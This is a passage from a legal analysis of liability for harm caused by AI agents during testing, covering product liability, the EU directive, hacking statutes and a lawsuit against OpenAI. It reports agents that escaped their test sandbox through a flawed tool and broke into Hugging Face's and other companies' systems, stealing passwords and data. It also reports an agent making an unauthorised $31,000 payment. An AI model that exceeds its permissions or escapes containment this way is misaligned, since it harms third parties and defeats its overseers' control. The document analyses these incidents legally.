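A court would use the agent's logs to classify the harmful step. It would check whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or actions linked that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission to take the step, and whether it had crossed a high-risk line without asking for confirmation. Yao would treat missing or selective logs as evidence against the company that controlled them.

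In one of Yao's examples, a user wanted a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and the agent agreed overnight to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. The payment was unauthorised, but it was a means to the user's goal, so Yao would not call it drift. The Hugging Face intrusion is not drift either, because a chain of actions connects the exercises with the attack. The e-mail deletions at the imaginary hospital would be drift.

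The framework separates these cases well, but its answers depend on the customer and the developer being different parties. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, and Yao uses that rule to move responsibility from the user to the developer. In an in-house test the developer also gives the instructions, so there is no separate user to move responsibility from. In the drift cases, Yao relies on strict product liability to hold the developer liable once the user is no longer responsible. Someone harmed by a test would then have to show that an unreleased model is a product.

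## Product liability for software, and why unreleased models mostly fall outside it

Product liability would let a victim base a claim on a defect in the model instead of the conduct of the people who tested it. Someone hit by a car with defective brakes can sue the carmaker without having bought anything from it, and sometimes without proving that any engineer was careless. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) considers this one of the most promising approaches to harm from AI. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, points out that product law has adapted to new technology before. In 1916, New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a car he had bought from a dealer, because cars had exposed the public to danger on a new scale.

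Under product liability, it does not matter much that the victim of a test is a stranger to the developer. But courts have rarely applied product liability to software, and it covers only products that somebody has sold or distributed.

### Why software makers have seldom paid

Choi observes that software failures escaped tort law for decades. One reason is the licence that users accept when they install a program. The New Republic's *Bad Code* reports that courts have consistently allowed these licences to disclaim almost all liability for defects. It quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, a prominent critic of this, as saying "there are no real consequences for having bad security".

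A software licence does not bind people who never accepted it. But for most of software's history, a crash mainly hurt the customer who had accepted the licence, and it usually cost money without injuring anyone. Choi thinks the old immunity from liability cannot last now that software controls cars, drones and medical devices.

Defining a defect is also difficult. Any large program contains bugs, and nobody can test every path through it, so a rule that treated each bug as a defect would make nearly all software defective. Choi would borrow an idea from car cases of the late 1960s, in which courts held carmakers liable for designs that made injuries worse, even though carmakers could not prevent every crash. Software makers would similarly have to make their programs fail safely. This idea suits hacking tests quite well, because a developer cannot promise that an agent will never misbehave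 but can arrange for a misbehaving agent to lose its connection.

Delta Air Lines' dispute with the security company CrowdStrike shows how much a contract can protect a software maker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that disabled more than eight million Windows machines. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. It cancelled 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million.

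Delta sued in Georgia that October. Its claims included strict liability for a defective product, but Delta withdrew that claim before the judge ruled. The case, which concerns perhaps the best-known software failure of the decade, will therefore not help settle whether software is a product.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe cut back Delta's fraud claims against CrowdStrike but let its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass proceed. Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike entered its computers without permission. The judge has not decided whether that is true.

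She was not persuaded by Delta's attempts to avoid the economic loss rule, which generally stops parties to a contract from suing in tort for losses the contract should govern. The contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the remaining claims to be worth single-digit millions at most. In its accounts for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

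Delta's passengers were closer to the position of someone harmed by a test, since they had no contract with CrowdStrike. They sued it for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025 because federal law bars state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025). An appeal court agreed in May 2026. That defence is specific to airlines and would not help an AI developer.

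### Products, services and a chatbot

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Lubin (2025), in *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, surveyed how far all fifty American states follow this definition and found that some require tangibility, some use broader definitions, and others have no definition. Courts disagree most about software built into a device and software that runs in the cloud, where most customers use the leading AI models.

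Ohio and Tennessee statutes define a product as tangible, as Berbari and Laws note. A survey by Bexis (2023), the pen name of an American defence lawyer, found that attempts to extend product liability to software had not done very well. On the same blog, Segura and Lanphear (2025) reported that product liability for software still depended on whether intangible things met the common-law definition of a product.

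Courts insisted on tangibility because they did not want doctors, architects or accountants to be strictly liable for their work. They confined strict liability to products and left services to negligence, but information did not fit clearly into either category. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating the wrong mushrooms. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the book's contents were ideas, and so not a product, although other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products.

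Sharkey points out that an AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and doubts that such a case should depend on whether the system's answer is more like a chart or a book. That distinction is less of a problem for an agent that breaks into a server, because the agent's actions cause the harm, rather than anything the victim reads.

Sharkey instead asks whether the reasons for strict liability apply, such as mass production, the difficulty of proving carelessness, and the maker's ability to spread losses through the price. On this basis, a federal court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not a product, and an Ohio court held that a swimming pool built as a one-off by a contractor was not one either. Another court held that mass-produced navigation charts were products. To Sharkey, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini look like mass-produced goods, while an agent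 trained on one law firm's files looks more like a service.

She also suggests assigning liability directly to the party that could most cheaply have avoided the accident. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app forced drivers to look away from the road. A Florida court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was best placed to control the risk.

Other courts are divided. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products, while a federal judge in the same state held that some of their features were. The most important AI case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued a chatbot company after he had long conversations with its chatbot and killed himself. According to Ramakrishnan, it was the first major tort suit over a chatbot built on a large language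 model, and the federal trial judge held that such a chatbot was a product.

She made that ruling on a motion to dismiss, before any facts had been proved, and applied it to defects in the app, not to the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, but victims can cite *Garcia*, and its reasoning applies to an agent's actions at least as well as to a chatbot's words. Some scholars favour the opposite approach. Musser (2025) would treat software development as a professional practice, so courts would again focus on the developers' conduct.

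### What would make a model defective

If a court accepts that a model is a product, the victim still has to show a defect. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture. Only this part of product law imposes truly strict liability, since the maker is liable however careful its factory was. Ordinary software rarely has such a defect because every copy is the same.

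Whether an AI model is defective in this sense depends on what counts as its blueprint. If the blueprint is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, every copy matches it exactly and no model is ever defective. If it is the developer's description of how the model should behave, a model that attacks a stranger departs from it, and the developer would be liable for almost any misconduct. Victims would prefer the second reading, but judges might hesitate to treat a company's published intentions as a guarantee, and a developer could escape such a rule by promising less.

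Most complaints about AI models are about design. The test in the 1965 Restatement (Second) was whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Sharkey explains that courts found this consumer-expectations test less suitable for complex products, although California still allows it where everyday experience is enough to judge the design.

An ordinary customer surely does not expect an AI agent to break into a company it was never told to attack. But a hacking evaluation has no ordinary customers. The people running ExploitGym expected attacks and had switched off safeguards to see them, though a victim could answer that even they expected the agents to attack only the targets in the exercises. The consumer-expectations test gives a fairly clear result when a released agent misbehaves in ordinary use, and a much less clear one for a prototype the public has never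 seen.

Most courts now weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Under the standard California jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reprints, the victim must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, how much that design would have cost, and how much it would have reduced performance.

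This would help victims, because in a negligence case they have to prove that a precaution was worthwhile. The 1998 Restatement is harder on victims because it requires them to identify a reasonable alternative design, but Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted that rule.

Hugging Face would have evidence for this test. OpenAI's own experiments suggest that its coding agent's instructions and review mode would have sharply reduced attacks outside the exercises. But OpenAI could say that those features, like the sandbox, were part of how it set up the evaluation and not part of the model's design. Much of what went wrong in July involved things a jury would not naturally call part of the product.

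Ramakrishnan makes a more general version of this objection. A model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it, is part of the design in the usual sense. If a prompt tells a chatbot to please the user at all costs, the jury can imagine a better one. But the central stage of training is an automated search, so the developer finds the model's weights rather than designing them. If the complaint is that the developer failed to test the model enough, a question about alternative designs would confuse the jury, while the negligence instruction would address the issue directly.

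Sharkey has argued that victims can use a developer's choices about training data and testing to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks that treating the case as a product claim will sometimes lead jurors to give those choices the wrong weight. His objection seems stronger for incidents during testing than for released chatbots, since a test incident usually involves several staff decisions over days or weeks.

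A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a non-obvious danger. Warnings matter to customers, but no label on OpenAI's prototype would have protected Hugging Face, which did not know the prototype existed.

Product liability is therefore less strict than its reputation suggests. Ramakrishnan describes the risk-benefit test and the rules on warnings as quite close to negligence. A victim claiming a design defect would still have to argue about which precautions were sensible, though in California the developer would carry more of the burden of proof.

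### Models that nobody has sold

The chatbot in *Garcia* easily met the requirement of a sale or distribution because the public was using it. Models under test usually do not meet it, though this depends on how they came to be tested.

The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased model that its developer, OpenAI, was testing. OpenAI had not sold, lent or offered it to anyone. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that uses an unreleased model as an online sales agent. The agent encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother has no product claim, even if every court agrees that models are products, because nobody distributed this model. He would have to sue in negligence.

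Courts have applied strict product liability beyond sales before. In *Price v. Shell Oil Co.* (1970), a mechanic was hurt when a ladder broke on a petrol truck that Shell had leased to his employer, and the Supreme Court of California extended strict liability to companies that lease or lend goods as a business. But Shell had still supplied the truck to another company. Ramakrishnan thinks covering a company's internal use, where nothing is distributed, would be a much more aggressive step.

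He also warns that, because product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, a court that relaxed the definition to cover AI developers might also cover a hobbyist who builds a free application on a free model. Courts could make an exception for the hobbyist, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

Sharkey's policy approach does not help the victim much either. An unreleased prototype is more like the one-off swimming pool than the mass-produced chart, and it has no price through which the developer could spread the losses. The developer probably could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That is a reason to make it pay under some rule, but it does not make the prototype something the developer has sold. Sharkey describes product liability as applying after a company releases a product into the marketplace.

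The July incident did involve at least one piece of commercially supplied software, the JFrog tool through which the agents escaped. Hugging Face might argue that the tool was defective, but it would have to persuade a court that a software tool was a product and that an undiscovered security flaw was a defect. JFrog would reply that OpenAI's agents had attacked the tool and that OpenAI had kept using it after earlier trouble.

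If a developer tests a model that is already on sale and the model breaks into a stranger's system, the developer has sold the product, but the harm came from the developer's own use of it. A carmaker would be in a similar position if an employee test-drove a car from a line already on sale, and the brakes failed and the car hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian could argue that the carmaker had sold thousands of cars with the same brakes, and the carmaker could respond that it had not sold the car that caused the injury.

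The carmaker's reply is less convincing for AI. Customers of a cloud service use the model on the developer's computers without receiving a copy, and those computers may be running the same weights as the test. If giving customers access counts as distribution, it is harder to explain why the same model is not a distributed product when an employee uses it.

But the employee is still not a customer, and the developer has often changed the model's instructions or switched off its safeguards, so the tested version differs from the one on sale. A victim would need to show that the version customers use has the same defect. No court appears to have decided whether product liability applies in this situation, and a victim would be unwise to rely on it alone.

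If an independent security firm buys ordinary access and runs its own test, the developer has distributed the model in the usual way, and the main obstacle to a product liability claim disappears. The developer might argue that the firm's set-up caused the harm. Sharkey would answer with *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn of asbestos parts that others had added later. In her view, developers may be liable for a model as a defective component of someone else's system.

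Developers sometimes give outside evaluators early access to unreleased models. Ramakrishnan considers a case in which a developer gives a copy to a trusted tester without properly checking the tester, and a malicious insider there steals the model and uses it to hurt people. He concludes that the victims would have to rely on negligence because the model was not sold or commercially distributed.

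This conclusion is less certain than the one about internal use, because the model has at least changed hands. The Restatement (Third) treats a company as a distributor if it hands out products to promote a commercial activity, as a shop does with free samples. A victim could argue that a developer lends its model to evaluators partly because good safety results help sell it.

The comparison to a sample is probably too weak. A sample goes to someone who might buy the product, while an evaluator receives the model to find out what is wrong with it. In some arrangements the developer also pays the evaluator, which is the reverse of a sale. A public evaluator such as AISI may have no commercial role at all.

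### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, expressly includes software, including AI systems, in the definition of a product. Makers are liable without fault if a defective product causes certain kinds of harm, and they cannot exclude that liability by contract. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product's safety.

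The directive also helps victims prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. A person harmed by a chatbot is in a much better position under these rules than in most American states.

The directive is of less use to someone harmed by a test, because the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* gives the definitions from the original proposal, which the final text kept. Placing on the market means first supplying a product for distribution, consumption or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A business puts a product into service if it is the first to use the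 product commercially in the Union and nobody has already placed it on the market.

These definitions are broader than the American concept of a sale. A developer that lends an unreleased model to a private evaluator in Paris for free arguably supplies it for use. One that runs its own tests in Dublin arguably puts the model into service, because the tests are the model's first use in the Union and the developer is a business.

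The counterargument is that testing is part of making a product and comes before its first use. Under European Commission guidance on product rules, handing over a pre-production unit for testing generally does not place it on the market. The guidance does not bind courts or address an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks a third party, but it suggests that the counterargument would succeed. A test conducted entirely in the United States would fall outside the definitions anyway, unless the developer had also supplied the model in Europe.

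Even a European victim who won this argument would often recover nothing. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises the directive as covering damage to natural persons, meaning human beings. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim, and neither could the company whose database Claude Opus 4.7 entered.

The directive also limits the types of damage that count. It now covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount (Covington, 2025), as well as the destruction or corruption of data. But it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes.

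If an agent deleted someone's family photographs from an online service, that person might have a claim because the data was destroyed. Stealing passwords from the service's staff only copies data, so neither the staff nor their employer would have a claim for the cost of replacing them. Most of the losses in the 2026 incidents came from copying data rather than destroying it.

None of those incidents comes under the directive in any case, since it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December to put the rules into national law, and many have been slow. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reports that the first country adopted its version around the start of 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*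 (2026) found draft bills in only about a third of member states as of June, so some will probably miss the deadline.

If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, victims there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

The United Kingdom will have two sets of rules. Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers goods and electricity but does not clearly cover software. Under that Act, a producer has a defence if it never supplied the product to anyone else, which would probably defeat a claim over a model that its developer had only tested in-house.

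## Whether intent matters

Models under test have rarely been sold as products, so most victims will have to rely on negligence or strict liability. Neither claim depends on whether anyone intended to break into the victim's computers. OpenAI could lose such a case even if it proved that it never wanted its agents to access Hugging Face's systems.

Other claims describe the events more naturally. Some anti-hacking statutes let the victim sue as well as letting the state prosecute. American judges have also extended an old tort, trespass to chattels, to cover interference with computers. These claims treat the intrusion itself as the wrong, so the two sides need not argue about whether the tester owed a duty or how good its sandbox was. But the victim has to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. That requirement is hard to apply in the 2026 cases, where the staff did not choose the victims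 and the agents that chose them are not people.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress enacted the main American hacking statute in 1984 and has since widened it to cover nearly every computer connected to the internet. Its subsections create separate offences that require different states of mind.

| Subsection | Forbidden conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Obtaining national security secrets by unauthorised access, then passing them on or keeping them | Knowing access, reason to believe the secrets could harm the United States, and wilful disclosure or retention |
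| (a)(2) | Unauthorised access that obtains information | Intentional access |
| (a)(3) | Unauthorised access to a non-public federal government computer | Intentional access |
| (a)(4) | Unauthorised access that furthers a fraud and obtains something of value | Knowledge and intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
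| (a)(5)(B) | Unauthorised access that causes damage | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Intentional access, with no mental element for the damage |
| (a)(6) | Trafficking in passwords | Knowledge and intent to defraud |
| (a)(7) | Threatening to damage a computer or expose its data | Intent to extort |

An agent that copies passwords and source code from a company's servers comes closest to committing the offence in (a)(2). If it also deletes records or leaves servers unusable, (a)(5) may apply. The remaining offences require a government target, stolen secrets, fraud or a threat.

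In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see a possible basis for liability in (a)(5)(B). They argue that it could be reckless to run a very capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off and some route to the internet. A prosecutor might well describe OpenAI's test that way. But the recklessness in (a)(5)(B) concerns the damage, and the access that causes it must still be intentional. On the ordinary reading, a tester that was reckless about whether its agents would get out has not intentionally accessed anything outside. Cohen and colleagues accept that Congress wrote these mental elements with humans in mind. When they published in August, no court had decided how to measure intent where an AI system caused the intrusion.

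Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator without waiting for a prosecutor. The victim can seek compensation or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face, which rebuilt servers and hired forensic specialists, should easily meet that threshold. It would have to prove the violation only on the balance of probabilities, but it would still have to prove the mental element.

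The same subsection ends by barring suits "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added the bar in 2001, after laptop owners had used the statute to sue Toshiba over a faulty disk controller. It would protect JFrog, whose tool contained the flaws through which OpenAI's agents escaped. OpenAI might also invoke it if Hugging Face's complaint were about a badly designed sandbox or a badly trained model, but Hugging Face would answer that it was suing over a break-in. The bar does not affect ordinary negligence claims under state law, but it suggests that Congress did not want the hacking statute to compensate people for harm caused by carelessness.

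### The Morris worm

The closest precedent also began as research. In the fall of 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a program to show how poor computer network security was. It spread between machines by exploiting flaws he had discovered and by guessing passwords. He wanted it to use little computing time and go unnoticed, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. But he worried that administrators would make their machines falsely report having a copy, so he programmed it to install itself one time in seven even when a machine reported having one.

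Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT. It multiplied much faster than he had expected, and machines at universities and military sites around the country crashed or froze. He and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

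Prosecutors charged Morris under an earlier version of (a)(5), which covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss. He argued that they also had to prove he intended the loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York disagreed. The original statute had stated the required mental state twice, once for the access and once for the damage. Congress removed the second mention in 1986, so the court read "intentionally" as applying only to the access. It upheld his conviction and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

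Under the ruling, a developer who intends the access cannot escape liability by saying that it was an experiment, that the program got out of hand or that nobody wanted any damage. Cohen and colleagues cite it for that reason, along with *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 ruling from Georgia in which a judge let a claim go ahead over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's systems.

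Neither case covers a laboratory that never intended any outside access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, though he lost control of how fast it multiplied, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice targets on computers where it could authorise the attacks, but it lost control of where the agents went. The laboratory's best argument comes from the *Morris* opinion, which quotes a Senate committee that wanted to punish deliberate break-ins, not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" ones.

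A developer that released a hacking agent on the internet to see which companies it could break into would be in Morris's position. None of the 2026 testers has described a test like that. AISI came closest because it deliberately gave its agents internet access, but nothing it has published suggests that it wanted them to act against real people.

### Hacking law in California and Europe

California has its own statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (section 502 of the Penal Code). One of its offences covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. Others cover taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", which includes viruses and worms.

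This wording is better for a victim than the federal statute's. A tester that starts an agent has arguably caused any access the agent gains, even if the tester accessed nothing itself. "Knowingly" is also easier to prove than "intentionally", because a person can know that something is happening without wanting it to. If OpenAI's staff had watched an agent enter an outside company's servers and let the run continue, they would have had the necessary knowledge even if they regretted it. But the victim must still show that somebody knew, and only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can bring a civil claim under Section 502.

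The British statute has a stricter knowledge requirement. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to secure access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so someone who released a worm like Morris's would be guilty in Britain even without choosing a target. A tester who believed the sandbox was sealed would not be guilty.

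In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that OpenAI had the intent that section 1 of the Act requires, and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm. Section 3 does cover recklessness about impairing a computer, but only where the person knows that the act itself is unauthorised, so it closes little of this possible gap in the law. The Act creates no civil claim, so a British victim would have to sue in tort.

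In the European Union, a 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computer systems. Companies can also be liable when poor supervision allowed a person under their authority to commit the offence. A badly supervised test of an AI agent comes close to fitting this rule, except that the offender must be a person.

### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is the tort of deliberately interfering with someone else's movable possessions. The defendant must intend the contact with the object but need not intend harm. A mistake about permission usually does not excuse the defendant.

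Trespass applies to computers as long as somebody directed the interference. In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), two teenage boys used a computer program to search for a telephone company's access codes, and the California Court of Appeal accepted that the electronic signals they sent could be a trespass. The program made the attempts, but the boys had directed it at that company. When an agent picks its own target, the victim has to establish the intent to make contact from something other than a person's choice of target.

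In tort law, a person can intend a result without wanting it, if they know it is substantially certain to follow. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests might be almost certain that an agent will eventually get into somebody's computer, but courts are unlikely to treat that as intent. The Restatement (Third) does not treat a company building a skyscraper as intending a worker's injury, even though the company can be fairly sure that some worker will get hurt. Someone harmed by an agent would have to show that the developer's staff were practically certain that a particular run would cause harm or that a particular target would be harmed.

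California also requires harm to the chattel itself. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent six critical e-mails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff. The state's supreme court rejected Intel's claim because the messages neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. Hugging Face could probably meet this requirement because it had to rebuild machines, but a company whose database an agent only read probably could not.

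### Who gains access when an agent acts

Before considering intent, a court has to decide who accessed the system. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, addressed that question for an AI shopping agent.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user tells it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, then sued in November 2025 under the federal statute and section 502. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued.

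On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The federal statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith read that word to mean a person. The Assistant was a tool, however advanced, so the court had to identify the person who used it to gain access. On these facts that person was the customer. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, and sending instructions to the customer's machine did not amount to accessing Amazon's computers. The section 502 claim failed for the same reason.

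Smith also worried that if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, ordinary shoppers might be guilty of helping it. Because the statute is mainly criminal, courts resolve genuine doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour, even in civil cases. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September and the ruling stood, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

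The ruling probably helps the victim of a test on the question of access. No customer was using OpenAI's agents, which ran in OpenAI's own research environment and reached Hugging Face without going through anyone's browser. If the agent is a tool, its user is the organisation running the test. The opinion expressly left open cases in which the company has more control over the agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that direct contact between the company's servers and the victim's might also lead to a different result. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives developers similar advice and warns them that a claim for trespass to chattels remains available where an agent ignores a site's terms.

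Treating the agent as a tool helps the victim less on the question of intent. A tool has no state of mind, so a court would have to find the intent in the people who used it. Perplexity had argued that any intent the Assistant had should count as the user's. Applied to a test, that argument would attribute the agents' intent to OpenAI. But Perplexity was describing software that had no aims beyond the user's instructions, and the court did not need to decide the point.

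### The suit against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, in the first case to raise these questions about a test. Hugging Face is not a party. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

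According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission or causing others to access them, taking or using data from them, and introducing a contaminant. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it.

LASST does not own the computers, so it cannot bring a civil claim under section 502 itself. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant sue over business practices that are unlawful under another statute or merely unfair. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST calls it unfair for OpenAI to leave others with the harm from its unsafe decisions. The complaint alludes to an open letter in which OpenAI and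 other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority.

The second argument, that the practice was unfair, may be more useful. To prove an unlawful practice, LASST has to prove a violation of section 502, including knowledge. California courts do not require intent for an unfair practice, so LASST could still have a case even if it fails to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion.

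A private claimant under this law must have lost money or property. LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public, and that it has held three such briefings. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds, because the association had diverted staff time to respond to a policy that it thought threatened its mission. Staff time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. OpenAI can argue that LASST has diverted nothing, because an AI safety group would brief people about AI incidents anyway. The claim would be much weaker in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot create a right to sue by spending money on opposing the defendant.

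LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, whether directly or through agents it develops or uses. It also asks for orders against unlawful or unfair business practices and for its legal fees. It does not ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not allow it to recover. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

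The first order may have limited effect because a ban on *knowingly* causing unauthorised access would not cover another accidental escape, which is the main danger. Judges are also reluctant to issue orders that only tell a defendant to obey the law. An order to cut research environments off from the internet, or to stop a test after a security alert, would be easier to enforce. The complaint cites other incidents that came to light after July as evidence that the problem is likely to recur, including an attack on the software repository RubyGems in May and intrusions into Australian government websites.

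OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident serious but said the suit was "completely without merit". No ruling had become public by early December 2026. The state judge will not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of section 502, because state courts have final authority over the meaning of California law.

According to Bot Mutiny, Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not acting, and he mentioned "structural reasons" without explaining them. A suit by Hugging Face would avoid the dispute over standing and could include a negligence claim.

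### California's bar on blaming the AI

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which lawmakers passed in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The section bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Under the section, a defendant can still present any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason why it should not be liable even if the claimant's facts are true. It can also offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was partly at fault.

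In a negligence case, OpenAI therefore could not argue that its agents' own decision to attack Hugging Face broke the causal link between the harm and anything its staff did. It could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the attack, or that other companies' security failures contributed. The barred argument is hard to separate from the one about foreseeability, since a defendant will often say an attack was unforeseeable because the agent thought of it unprompted. A judge will have to prevent defendants from reintroducing the barred defence as evidence about foreseeability.

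Section 1714.46's bar on blaming the AI does less for a section 502 claim than LASST needs. It helps with the words "causes to be accessed", because OpenAI cannot argue that the agents, rather than the company, caused the access. But the claimant must also prove knowledge, and the bar does not establish it or stop a defendant from denying it. The bar applies only in civil cases, so it would not help a prosecutor.

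### What the staff knew

The most conventional approach is to look for intent in the minds of employees. Employers are generally liable for crimes their employees commit on the job, so the case would be easy if one engineer had told the agents to raid Hugging Face.

Lotz quotes LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". American law treats wilful blindness as knowledge, but the US Supreme Court has defined it narrowly, as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. According to the abstract of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

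The public record partly supports a finding of wilful blindness. By 7 July, staff knew that agents had taken over the package tool. But they had also spent two days repairing it, and people who are wilfully blind to a problem do not usually try to fix it. OpenAI's repairs may have been inadequate, but that would suggest negligence rather than wilful blindness. Internal messages could change this assessment, for instance if they showed that someone had warned that agents were entering outside systems and a manager had told the team to stop looking.

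Former prosecutors differ mainly in emphasis. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Michael Zweiback says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would then have to decide whether to make an example of it. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thinks it would be a "pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies intended the break-ins. Raj's argument is stronger on unauthorised access because of how the federal statute is written.

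An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, including those in which someone uses agents to take data for an unlawful purpose. The order did not change what prosecutors have to prove. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models intending to commit a crime. None of the companies that disclosed test incidents fits that description.

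Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But like a public warning, it would count against a company that correctly identified a danger and then ran the test without dealing with it.

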